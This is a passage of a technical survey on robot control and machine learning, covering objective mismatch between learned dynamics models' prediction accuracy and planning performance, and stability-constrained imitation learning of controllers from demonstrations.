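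Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region*, keep the linear model but restrict where the optimiser may use it. An ordinary trust region is a ball or an ellipsoid around the current point, so it allows equally large steps forwards and backwards. Theirs also requires the contact forces predicted by the linear model to be physically possible, which rules out pulling. They use this region in a loop much like iLQR, with a rollout, a linearisation and an improvement step.

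In Suh and colleagues' simplest example, a ball has to push a box 2 centimetres. The first linearisation is at the point of contact, where it underestimates the effect of a push, so the first command is 3 centimetres and the box goes too far. The second is well inside the pushing regime, and the command drops to 2.02 centimetres, which puts the box within a millimetre of the goal. Relinearising works here because the first step landed on the correct side of the jump. When the ball starts further away, even the smoothed derivative is close to zero and gives the optimiser almost no guidance, so they first bring the robot into contact by a separate rule. On a real robot hand turning a cube, they chained such local plans into 150 consecutive movements before the hand overheated. For goals that need more exploration, the local method still depends on a good initial guess.

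## Accurate learned dynamics models that give poor control

A neural network can fit the pole's full nonlinear motion from recorded data, so a designer who plans with one avoids linearisation error. The network's one-step prediction error on held-out data is also a convenient surrogate for control performance. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models with lower prediction error also give better control, and found that often they did not. They call this problem objective mismatch, because the designer trains the model to predict transitions, then uses it to earn a reward that played no part in the training.

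### Prediction likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues used PETS, an established algorithm that alternates between running trials and fitting a model to them. The model is a neural network, or an ensemble of five, that outputs a probability distribution over the next state. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, $\sum_i\log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$, where $s_i'$ is the state that followed action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The log-likelihood is high when the model assigned high probability to the recorded next states.

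PETS chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling, and has no separate controller network. At each step of the cart-pole task, it draws 400 random sequences of 25 actions, predicts the reward of each with the model, and keeps the best 40. It then draws 400 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 40. After five rounds, it applies only the first action of the plan, reads the new state and starts again.

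The experiment covered 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, Lambert and colleagues measured the reward, averaged over ten trials, and the log-likelihood on three kinds of dataset. The expert data came from high-reward runs only. The on-policy data came from the end of a PETS run that had solved the task. The third dataset covered the whole space of states and actions, with a regular grid of 16,807 points for the cart-pole and 200,000 random samples for the half-cheetah. These were the correlations between log-likelihood and reward:

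| Dataset | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state and action space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On the cart-pole, the correlation between likelihood and reward weakens as the data cover more than expert trajectories. Even a correlation of 0.59 means that likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variance in reward, and on the grid it accounts for almost none. The correlation is also weak on the half-cheetah, but there it is lowest on the expert data, where the models fall into two clusters. Lambert and colleagues connect these clusters with an unrecoverable failure in early trials.

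The grid result arises because the grid overlaps little with the states that PETS visits, so the score mostly reflects predictions for states the controller never reaches. The correlation rose slightly when Lambert and colleagues evaluated the likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single transitions, where one outlier can dominate a batch.

They also trained cart-pole models on the grid data and ran the controller after every epoch, or pass through the data. With the probabilistic networks, the reward peaked and then declined, while the validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 epochs. Selecting the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a worse controller. However, the loss on the on-policy data started to rise before the reward fell, so for a task this simple, a validation set closer to the states the controller visits would have given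 some warning.

### A model altered to fail

Lambert and colleagues started with a single cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then adjusted only its last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the parameters, to lower the reward. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs no derivatives, with a large penalty for any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. Along an expert trajectory, the altered model led to much the same planned actions as the original, except for a peak at step 25.

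The search proves that a model can predict accurately and still give poor control, even when it is close to a model that gives good control. A designer who compared the two by validation likelihood would choose the altered model, which controls worse. The search does not show how often ordinary training produces such models, because it was designed to find them.

For *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, in which a simulated craft must touch down softly on a pad. "World model" is the current name for a learned dynamics model, especially one that predicts a compressed internal state. They again planned with the cross-entropy method. In five of eight training runs with identical code and different random seeds, the planner's return collapsed late in training while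 the validation loss kept improving. On Reacher, a simulated arm, none of the eight runs collapsed.

The collapse was hard to foresee. One seed led to it on one type of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 summary statistics computed from the models and the logged data, and none predicted the collapse better than chance could explain. The most promising one failed when tested on twelve new runs. They had claimed in an earlier version of their paper that one such statistic could identify good checkpoints, but the evidence came from a single run, and they withdrew the claim.

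Five out of eight is far too many to dismiss, but the figure comes from one small task, and the Reacher result shows that the outcome depends heavily on the task.

### How a small average error ruins a plan

A model's average error over thousands of transitions gives little weight to the few that decide a task, but a planner's choice can depend heavily on those few. Suppose 99 plans in every 100 earn a return of 100, and the model predicts this exactly. The remaining plan leads to a fall and earns 20, but the model misses the fall and predicts 110. The average error over all plans is only 0.9, yet a planner that picks the highest predicted return will choose the plan that leads to the fall.

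A search over 10 random plans includes one of the bad ones about 10 per cent of the time, so the chosen plan's actual return averages 92. A search over 400 plans includes one 98 per cent of the time, and the average actual return falls to 21, even though the average predicted return, the surrogate measure, rises from 101 to 110.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the model had been wrong by the same 90 points in the pessimistic direction, the search would never have picked those plans, and the error would have done no harm. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that a controller may steer toward the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, while an inaccurate model may work well if its errors lie in states the controller never visits. Researchers call the first problem model exploitation. *Goodhart in the Planner*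 (2026) reports a similar failure when a planner searches harder against a reward model fitted to human preferences.

The traditional argument for training on accuracy is a result called the simulation lemma. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per step. In the version that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the gap between a controller's predicted and true return is at most

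$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error on the states visited by the controller that collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far the new controller's choices differ from the old one's in any state. Better training reduces $\epsilon_{\hat M}$, but $\epsilon_\pi$ grows as the new controller moves away from the old one, which it is usually meant to do.

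*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks a different question, whether the model at least ranks controllers in the right order. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that a model which gets the order wrong anywhere also reverses some pair of nearly optimal controllers, unless it predicts the same return for every controller. The reversal may be tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the model's one-step probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event). Rearranging the paper's bound, the model and reality cannot rank two controllers in opposite orders with both gaps larger than

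$$\varepsilon=\frac{H(H-1)}{H-1+1/\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10 over 10 steps, but about 50 out of 100 over 100 steps. So a model that is adequate for short plans may be useless for long ones. Because $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, a low average loss does not guarantee that it is small.

In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) studied which prediction errors do the most damage in world models that predict the screen of Atari games. They compared sixty-step predictions with real play under the same actions, using a separate detector to read rewards and game endings from pairs of frames. Then they replaced a few predicted frames with real ones and measured how much the error in total reward fell. Replacing the frames around rewards and endings removed a median of 70 per cent of the error. Replacing the same number of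 random frames removed 17 per cent, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel error removed 15 per cent. The frames around rewards and endings had a slightly lower median pixel error than the other frames.

The pattern held in 39 of 44 combinations of game and model. Boxing was an exception for one model, which predicted a return of 6.67 when the true return was 2.31, mostly because of errors away from the real events. Researchers still often judge world models by image quality, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that this repeats objective mismatch in a new form.

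LunarLander also has a decisive event, a crash, which carries a 100-point penalty. The world models predicted a penalty of about 80 points when given the observation of the crash, but only 7 to 10 when predicting it 25 steps ahead. The planner therefore relied mainly on the small rewards along the way. However, Smolyanskiy and Shock found the same shortfall in healthy and collapsed runs, so it does not explain why only some runs collapsed.

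### Concentrating on the states that matter

If accuracy matters more in some states than in others, the simplest remedy is to weight the training loss accordingly. Lambert and colleagues multiplied each transition's loss by a factor proportional to $e^{-d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the distance to the nearest point of an expert trajectory. On the cart-pole, this let PETS reach good performance with fewer data points, although results became more variable with larger datasets.

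Weighting training points by their closeness to an expert trajectory requires such a trajectory, which is often what the designer is trying to find. Performance also declined when the training points lay too close to the expert's path, because the model had learned nothing about the states that the controller reached after small departures. Weighting by reward would avoid the need for an expert, but states near the goal would get most of the weight and the path to the goal would get little.

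Changing the mix of training data does not always help. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, retrained a world model for a block-pushing task after raising the share of examples from regions with sparse data from 27 to 44 per cent. Planning success in those regions rose by 1.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −3.6 to +6.0.

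Another option is to change the kind of model. Liu and Tang compared a network trained on mean squared error, which computes a single best estimate of the next frame, with a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame. In the game Freeway, the detector found 9 per cent of the reward events in the first network's predictions and 94 per cent in the diffusion model's, and the diffusion model's error in predicted return was about three quarters lower. In Breakout, the share of events found rose only from 7 to 23 per cent.

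### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A designer can also leave the model alone and discourage the planner from relying on it where it may be wrong. The usual method trains several networks on the same data from different starting parameters. Where data are plentiful they tend to agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. The planner then maximises

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

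where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the disagreement between the networks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wei and colleagues describe such pessimistic penalties as a way to prevent model exploitation in offline learning, where nobody can collect new data to correct the model.

The penalty misses errors that the networks share, and networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. It can also make control worse. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles, which it sensed by lidar. Without a penalty, 26 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. With $\lambda=1$ the rate rose to 30 per cent, and with $\lambda=5$ to 34 per cent. The penalty favoured places where the model's predictions were consistent, which were not the places far from obstacles. The correlation between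 disagreement and closeness to a collision was below 0.15.

With the same model and planner, a penalty based on the shortest predicted lidar distance cut collisions to 1 per cent, and one from a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14 per cent. Both penalties target collisions directly, but this approach requires knowing the harm in advance and having a sensor or labels for it. Wang limits the finding to tasks where the robot sees only part of the situation and the cost changes abruptly, and says that uncertainty penalties work better when the state is fully visible and the dynamics are smooth.

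On LunarLander, an unfamiliarity penalty would have had little to act on. Smolyanskiy and Shock measured how far the planner's predicted states lay from the training data, and the distance stayed flat throughout training, even in the runs that collapsed. (The test stopped before the craft touched the ground, so it may have missed the part that mattered.)

*Second Thoughts* (2026) adds a different safeguard for systems that have both a trained controller and a planner. It compares the predicted return of a new plan with repeated predictions of the return from the actions the controller would take. A high predicted return for the plan does not justify overriding the controller if the controller would do just as well.

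### Training the model for its use

Decision-aware model learning builds the purpose of the model into its loss. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with this aim, and the largest group tries to make the model agree with reality about values instead of states. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward expected from state $s$. A value-aware loss penalises

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)^2,$$

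where $p$ gives the true probabilities of the next state and $\hat p$ the model's. For a designer who does not care where the cart ends up, a wrong cart position costs almost nothing under this loss. A prediction that turns a fall into a recovery costs a lot. Related methods, which *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) summarises, give more weight to transitions that strongly affect the controller's gradient, or supply the model with the goal so that it concentrates on relevant parts of an image.

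$V$ is unknown at the start, so the algorithm has to estimate it, often using the same model. A wrong estimate makes training prioritise accuracy in the wrong places. A model fitted to one task's values may also be poor for another task, but planning for new goals is one of the main reasons to learn a dynamics model.

Some methods differentiate the task reward through the planner and update the model's parameters to improve control. Lambert and colleagues accepted that this solves the mismatch in theory, but found that the approaches available in 2020 were hard to scale to complex systems.

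Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the controller on a single objective. If $q$ is the model's transition probability and all rewards are positive, they replace the reward with

$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\log r(s,a)+\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

The middle term is negative when the model makes a transition more likely than it really is, so it lowers $\tilde r$ for a controller that relies on a recovery that happens only in the model. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and any controller, the expected discounted sum of $\tilde r$ under the model never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. Raising this sum therefore raises a lower bound on real performance.

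The best model under this objective is not the most accurate one. In a stochastic environment, it produces high-reward trajectories more often than the environment itself does, which can help the controller explore, and the middle term corrects for this optimism. Because $p$ is unknown, the algorithm trains a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's and derives the ratio from the classifier's output. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect, and the version for harder tasks departs from the theory in other ways. The algorithm matched earlier model-based methods and beat them on some tasks where exploration is hard.

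The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists objective mismatch as an open challenge for which a general solution "remains elusive".

### The gap in current world models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next image. Like many recent world models, it does not predict physical states. Cheung and He continued training a released model of this type and tested a planner that used it after each epoch. In the block-pushing task, the first epoch cut the one-step prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90 to 94.4 per cent. The next four epochs cut the error by a further 11 per cent, but success ended at 94.7 per cent. Across the fifteen checkpoints from the first epoch onwards, in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

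Because a planner with 94 per cent success has little room to improve, Cheung and He looked separately at starting positions where the training data were sparse. Success there began at 80 per cent, rose to 89 after the first epoch and finished at 87.5, so the later gains in accuracy did not improve success from these positions either. In a second task, steering through a doorway between two rooms, cutting the error by 93 per cent changed success by −0.7 points, within a range of −4.2 to +3.1.

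The experiment used one small architecture and simulated tasks, and each evaluation could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. Including the starting checkpoint changes the correlation to −0.88, but this depends entirely on that first epoch. The most likely explanation is that a crude model benefits from better prediction, but the benefit runs out early. The results from Wang's robot are consistent with this. Three of the four models tested differed by a factor of two in prediction error but gave statistically equivalent rewards. The fourth, an ensemble, had the second-lowest error but produced the worst driving.

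Frequent replanning made up for the walking robots' imperfect simulator, but it is less reliable here. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning five steps ahead without checking the real outcome succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Replanning from a new observation after every step raised this only to 30 per cent, while planning thirty steps ahead without feedback succeeded in 36 per cent. Feedback corrected the planner's estimate of where it was, but five steps were too few to show whether a plan was leading towards a distant target.

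Other results are more reassuring about the exploitation of model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing up, even though its planner follows the model's gradients, which could lead it towards those errors. The difference was probably small because the plans were short and the system replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a navigation task. All of them overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for thirty-step plans. The paper attributes the overestimates to how its value function was trained, and found no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation to a sampling planner made exploitation worse.

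These comparisons all require running the planner in the environment, and Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that a small number of these runs is the practical way to choose between checkpoints. Even with 20 episodes per LunarLander checkpoint, though, returns varied so much between episodes that they had to average over seven neighbouring checkpoints to see the trend.

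## A linear controller fitted to too few or too similar demonstrations

A designer without a trustworthy model can instead fit a controller to an expert's demonstrations, but a low loss on those demonstrations can be just as misleading as a model's low prediction error. An example with a one-parameter controller shows why.

### Four demonstrations and one gain

Take a system with one state and one action, $x^+=1.2x+u$, where $x^+$ is the next state. Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent per step. The expert applies $u=-0.7x$ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average this halves the state at every step, since $1.2-0.7=0.5$. The designer starts the system from four different states, records the expert's first action each time, and fits $u=kx$ by least squares without an intercept:

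$$\hat k=\frac{\sum_i x_iu_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Under the fitted controller the next state is $(1.2+\hat k)x$, so the loop is stable only if $\hat k$ lies between −2.2 and −0.2. Above −0.2, the correction is too weak or has the wrong sign. Below −2.2, each correction overshoots the target by more than the original error.

The fitted gain varies around the expert's gain of −0.7 with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}=0.25/r$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square size of the four states. The table compares small states with large ones.

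| | States of size 0.1 | States of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gain | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Chance of an unstable controller | 70% | 0.003% |
| Expected training error | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Expected held-out error, states of the same size | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Expected held-out error, states of size 2 | 25.25 | 0.3125 |

The errors are mean squared differences between the controller's action and the recorded one. Fitting one parameter to four points removes a quarter of the noise variance from the training error, so its expected value is $0.25\times\tfrac34$. On new demonstrations, the error is the noise variance plus the effect of the error in the gain, $0.25+(0.25/r)^2r^2$. The $r$ cancels because the gain fitted to the small states is twenty times less certain but multiplies states that are twenty times smaller.

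With states of size 0.1, 42 per cent of fits are too weak and 27 per cent too strong. A gain one standard error above the expert's, 1.8, triples the state at every step. More data of the same kind helps slowly, since it takes 1,600 demonstrations at size 0.1 to match four at size 2. Testing on larger states would reveal the problem, as the last row shows, but a designer who had such recordings would have used them for training.

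### Why a steady expert leaves a poor record

A competent expert keeps the system near its target, so the demonstrations contain little about how to recover from anywhere else. If the four pairs come from a long run instead of four chosen starting points, the expert's own noise is the only disturbance, and the states settle at a size of about 0.58. A controller fitted to four pairs with states of that size is unstable about 12 per cent of the time.

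Starting some demonstrations far from the target, or disturbing the expert on purpose, improves the fit. Using a steadier expert does not, because halving the noise in the expert's actions also halves the size of the states, so the standard error stays at 0.43. If the noise comes from the instrument that logs the actions and never reaches the system, a steadier expert makes the fit worse, because the states shrink while the noise stays the same.

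With several state variables, the states also have to vary in every direction. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) gives a precise condition for linear systems with a stabilising expert. If the variance of the expert's states is at least some fixed amount in every direction, there is a level of imitation error, measured against the expert's intended action without noise, below which every fitted controller is stable, however long the run. In the scalar example, the error must stay below $0.25r^2$ to guarantee stability, which is 0.0025 for the small states and 1 for the large ones. The expected error is 0.0625 in both cases.

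The demonstrations for the plasma, a gas of charged particles, are missing a direction. The expert cancels the electric field exactly and starts from a disturbance in one wave pattern, so a second unstable pattern never appears in the record. Xia and colleagues construct a controller that copies the expert except for a tiny constant push in the second pattern. Its imitation error can be made arbitrarily small, but the push starts a field that grows by about 29 per cent per unit of time until it is large. They chose this controller by hand, so the theorem does not establish how often training would produce one like it.

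More demonstrations can improve the held-out fit without improving control. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) presents a benchmark based on a table game in which players strike a ball with pegs. As the training data grew from 80,000 to 5 million timesteps, cloned controllers predicted the expert's actions on held-out states more accurately (R² rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but the gap between their play and the expert's stayed flat. A controller cloned from human play followed the ball, but its peg drifted to the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go.

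### The Kalman constraint

A designer who knows the dynamics can rule out many bad gains before looking at the data. Palan, Barratt and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, require the fitted gain to be optimal for some LQR problem. The designer does not have to know which one. For a controller $u=Kx$, the constraint is that matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$ exist with

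$$Q+A^\top P(A+BK)-P=0,\qquad RK+B^\top P(A+BK)=0,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are positive semidefinite and $R$ is positive definite. The second equation makes $Kx$ the cheapest action when the future cost is $x^\top Px$, and the first makes $x^\top Px$ the cost that $K$ actually incurs. The name refers to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear controller is optimal.

In the scalar example, the constraint admits gains between −1.2 and about −0.37, which are all stable because they multiply the state by a factor between 0 and 0.83 at each step. It also admits the unstable gain $K=0$, which lets the state grow by 20 per cent per step. This gain satisfies both equations when $P=Q=0$, because doing nothing is optimal if the state is not penalised. With demonstrations of size 0.1, an exact solution of the problem as written would give $K=0$ about 42 per cent of the time. Requiring $Q$ to be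 positive definite rules this gain out.

With that correction every fit is stable, but 87 per cent of the fits from small states are at one end or the other of the permitted range. The stability comes from the constraint, and the data do little more than determine which end a fit reaches.

Finding the best gain under the constraint is hard because the equations multiply the unknown $P$ and $R$ by the unknown $K$. If either side is fixed, the remaining problem is convex and a standard solver can handle it. Palan and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps:

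1. Hold $P$, $Q$ and $R$ fixed, and choose the $K$ that best balances fit to the demonstrations against violation of the two equations.
2. Hold $K$ fixed, and choose the $P$, $Q$ and $R$ that come closest to making it optimal.
3. Add the remaining violation to a running total, which makes the same violation more expensive in the next round.

Palan and colleagues run the method once from zero and five times from random matrices, and keep the gain with the lowest loss on the demonstrations. The method may stop at a solution that is not the best. In a longer version of the paper, they call it "simply a sophisticated heuristic".

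The published experiment used random systems with two states and two inputs, and an LQR expert with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each action. Over ten random seeds for each number of demonstrations, ordinary fitting often gave a controller with infinite long-run cost, and fitting with the constraint never did. The average cost for ordinary fitting leaves out the infinite values, so it understates how badly ordinary fitting did. The longer version of the paper adds systems with four states and larger noise, a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight, and demonstrations in which each recorded input had a 10 per cent chance of a flipped sign. The constrained method also had a finite cost every time in these added tests.

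In all of these tests, the expert really was a noisy LQR controller and the method used the true $A$ and $B$. The accompanying code, cvxgrp's *lfd_lqr*, requires both matrices as inputs, which ordinary behaviour cloning does not need.

### Experts who are not solving an LQR problem

Suppose the expert corrects gently on purpose, with $u=-0.25x$. This controller is stable and shrinks the state by 5 per cent per step, but it falls outside the range the constraint allows. Even with unlimited data, the constrained fit settles on a gain near −0.37, which shrinks the state by 17 per cent per step. The faster correction may be welcome if the aim is to reach the target quickly, but Palan and colleagues' motivating example is comfortable driving, where the designer wants to copy the expert's gentleness.

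Havens and Hu (2021) tested this case in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*. They replaced the Kalman constraint with a weaker one, that the closed loop be stable. A gain $K$ stabilises the loop if some positive definite $P$ makes $x^\top Px$ fall at every step. This condition is convex when written in terms of $P^{-1}$ and $KP^{-1}$, so the algorithm can take a gradient step on the imitation loss and then move to the nearest point that satisfies the condition.

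The experiments used ten random systems with four states and two inputs, each with an expert that was stable but close to instability. Ordinary fitting often produced unstable controllers. The Kalman constraint produced stable ones, but their motion differed from the expert's, and a large gap remained even with 50 demonstrations. The stability constraint kept this gap small regardless of the number of demonstrations. With LQR experts, the Kalman constraint did better than the stability constraint and was hard to beat when demonstrations were few. The Kalman constraint's stronger assumption, that the expert is an LQR controller, therefore helps when it is true but otherwise introduces a lasting bias.

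A stability constraint matters most when the expert's own controller is close to instability. In the scalar example, four demonstrations of size 2 from the gentle expert give an unstable controller 34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.003 per cent for the original expert. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) also found, in experiments with LQR experts, that the constraint had more effect the more fragile the expert was. Without control, the state in those experiments could grow 3.6-fold per step, and plain cloning still had a median final error of 504 after 200 training trajectories.

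*Learning to control from expert demonstrations* (2022) instead combines recorded runs into a stabilising controller, without assuming anything about what the expert is optimising. The method requires sufficiently long runs, and at least one more run than there are state variables. The expert need not be linear, but it must be possible to make the system linear with a change of variables and a suitable control law.

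The expert may also be bad. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) describes a test with a deliberately aggressive and noisy expert. The algorithm rejected any update that would lose the stabilising behaviour of a known safe controller, and the learned controller moved towards the expert without copying its instability. This protection requires a safe controller before training starts.

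### Wrong dynamics behind the constraint

A constraint computed from a wrong model can admit unstable gains or exclude good ones. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the state shrinks without control, and uses 0.9 instead of 1.2. The Kalman constraint then admits gains between −0.9 and 0, but those above −0.2 are unstable on the real system. With demonstrations of size 0.1, 42 per cent of fits fall in this unstable range. The constraint excludes controllers that overshoot but allows ones that are too weak. If the designer uses 1.5 instead, every admitted gain is stable, but the constraint excludes the expert's gain of −0.7.

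A constraint that assumes the wrong sign for the action's effect does more harm than no constraint. For example, crossed wiring might reverse the action, so that the real system is $x^+=1.2x-u$ and the expert uses $u=0.7x$. With demonstrations of size 2, ordinary least squares almost always finds a stabilising gain near 0.7. A constraint that assumes the opposite sign moves the gain to −0.37, and the state then grows by 57 per cent per step.

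A controller fitted under the plain stability constraint can be unstable if the model is even slightly wrong. With demonstrations of size 0.1, the best fit lies at the edge of the stable range about 70 per cent of the time. At the edge where $k=-0.2$, the state grows if the true coefficient is 1.21 instead of 1.2.

Havens and Hu add a margin by constraining how strongly the loop can amplify disturbances (its $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm), so that the controller stays stable for every modelling error up to a chosen size. If the coefficient 1.2 may be wrong by up to 0.2 either way, the permitted gains shrink to the range from −2.0 to −0.4. In their experiments with robust experts, this constraint produced controllers that amplified disturbances much less than those from the other methods. However, the designer has to choose the margin, and a margin larger than the expert's own biases the fit again.

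A controller designed from estimates of $A$ and $B$ still needs a margin. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) gives an example in which controllers designed for the estimated system were often unstable on the true one, even with abundant data. It proposes bounding the estimation error and designing one controller that works for every system within the bound.

### Stability terms for neural networks

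A neural network has no single gain to constrain, and ordinary cloning does not reliably make it stable. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action of a trained controller and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank as the controller kept responding. Across the simulated robot-arm tasks, states where the deviation clearly shrank were rare. Many measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, but growth was common among the rest.

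Stable-BC adds a stability penalty to the imitation loss. As Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stable-BC*, the algorithm linearises the closed loop at every recorded state and minimises

$$\sum_{(x,u)}\Big[\|u-\pi_\theta(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i\big)\Big],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of the linearised error dynamics. A positive real part means that a small departure from the recorded state grows. When the robot shares its surroundings with something it cannot model, such as a puck or another driver, the penalty covers only the robot's own part of the dynamics. A further term then discourages strong reactions to the surroundings.

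Both penalties can work against the task. A robot that is perfectly stable may come to rest before it has finished, and one that never reacts to the puck cannot hit it. The compromise worked well in Mehta and colleagues' tests, in which ten people each taught a robot arm to play simplified air hockey. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data, Stable-BC made more consecutive hits than plain cloning. With 20 minutes of data pooled from all ten people, the two methods did about equally well, as the scalar example would suggest if the pooled data covered more situations.

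The penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a constraint would. It applies only at recorded states, and training may trade it off against the imitation error. It also falls to zero once the eigenvalues' real parts reach zero, so it does not reward a stability margin. Stability of the linearised system at each state also does not ensure stability along a path, because a system whose dynamics change over time can be unstable even if every frozen snapshot is stable.

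Shen, Peng and Huang (2025), in *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, object that Stable-BC also needs an accurate dynamics model, and that its eigenvalue calculations become too expensive when there are many state variables. Their own method, DeCIL, learns to predict the next state from the demonstrations. A second network, trained to remove artificial noise from such predictions, then outputs the action. These are some of the rewards they report:

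| Task | Plain cloning | Stable-BC | DeCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road intersection, 2 demonstrations | 6.95 | 10.66 | 8.99 |
| Road intersection, 50 demonstrations | 14.05 | 14.88 | 14.53 |
| Closing a drawer, no noise | 4,253 | 4,248 | 4,378 |
| Closing a drawer, most noise | 824 | 927 | 4,002 |
| Pulling a coffee cup, most noise | 2,502 | 2,392 | 2,366 |

Stable-BC performs best on the intersection task, where the state has few variables and the car's dynamics are trivial. On the robot-arm tasks it does about as well as plain cloning. DeCIL does far better at closing a drawer under noise, but no better at pulling the cup. Shen and colleagues' analysis shows that training makes the network less sensitive to errors, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee that errors shrink from step to step.

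A diffusion policy produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) trains this process so that different starting values lead to similar actions, which often improves performance, especially with little data. However, consistent actions do not guarantee that the robot is stable. In the scalar example, a sampler that always returned $1.8x$ would be perfectly consistent but would triple the state at every step.

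Stronger guarantees again depend on known linear dynamics. *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method that keeps a simple position controller within a prescribed stability region throughout training, so training can safely stop early. The best controller in its example lies on the boundary of that region, but the boundary includes a margin, so disturbances there still die away.

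*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a neural network that copies a slower steering controller. The method bounds the network's nonlinear parts and searches for a quadratic function of the state that decreases at every step, whatever the network does within those bounds. Training is limited to controllers for which this search succeeds. The method also replaces the plain imitation error with a measure of how much worse the slower controller would do on its own objective if it had to start with the network's steering command, because equal steering errors can have very different consequences on a straight and in a bend. The method worked on a physical vehicle, but the stability guarantee applies to a linear vehicle model that assumes the tyres barely slip.

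## Small imitation errors that grow over time

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images of the road. Later versions learned from a person at the wheel. Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so their driving gave the network few examples of how to recover. Pomerleau created these examples artificially. He shifted and rotated each image to show the road as it would look from a misaligned van, and paired it with the steering that would bring the van back.

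The unstable controllers in the previous section came from poor fits. But drift can ruin a run even when the fit is very good, because small errors can add up over the whole run.

### One mistake and the rest of the run

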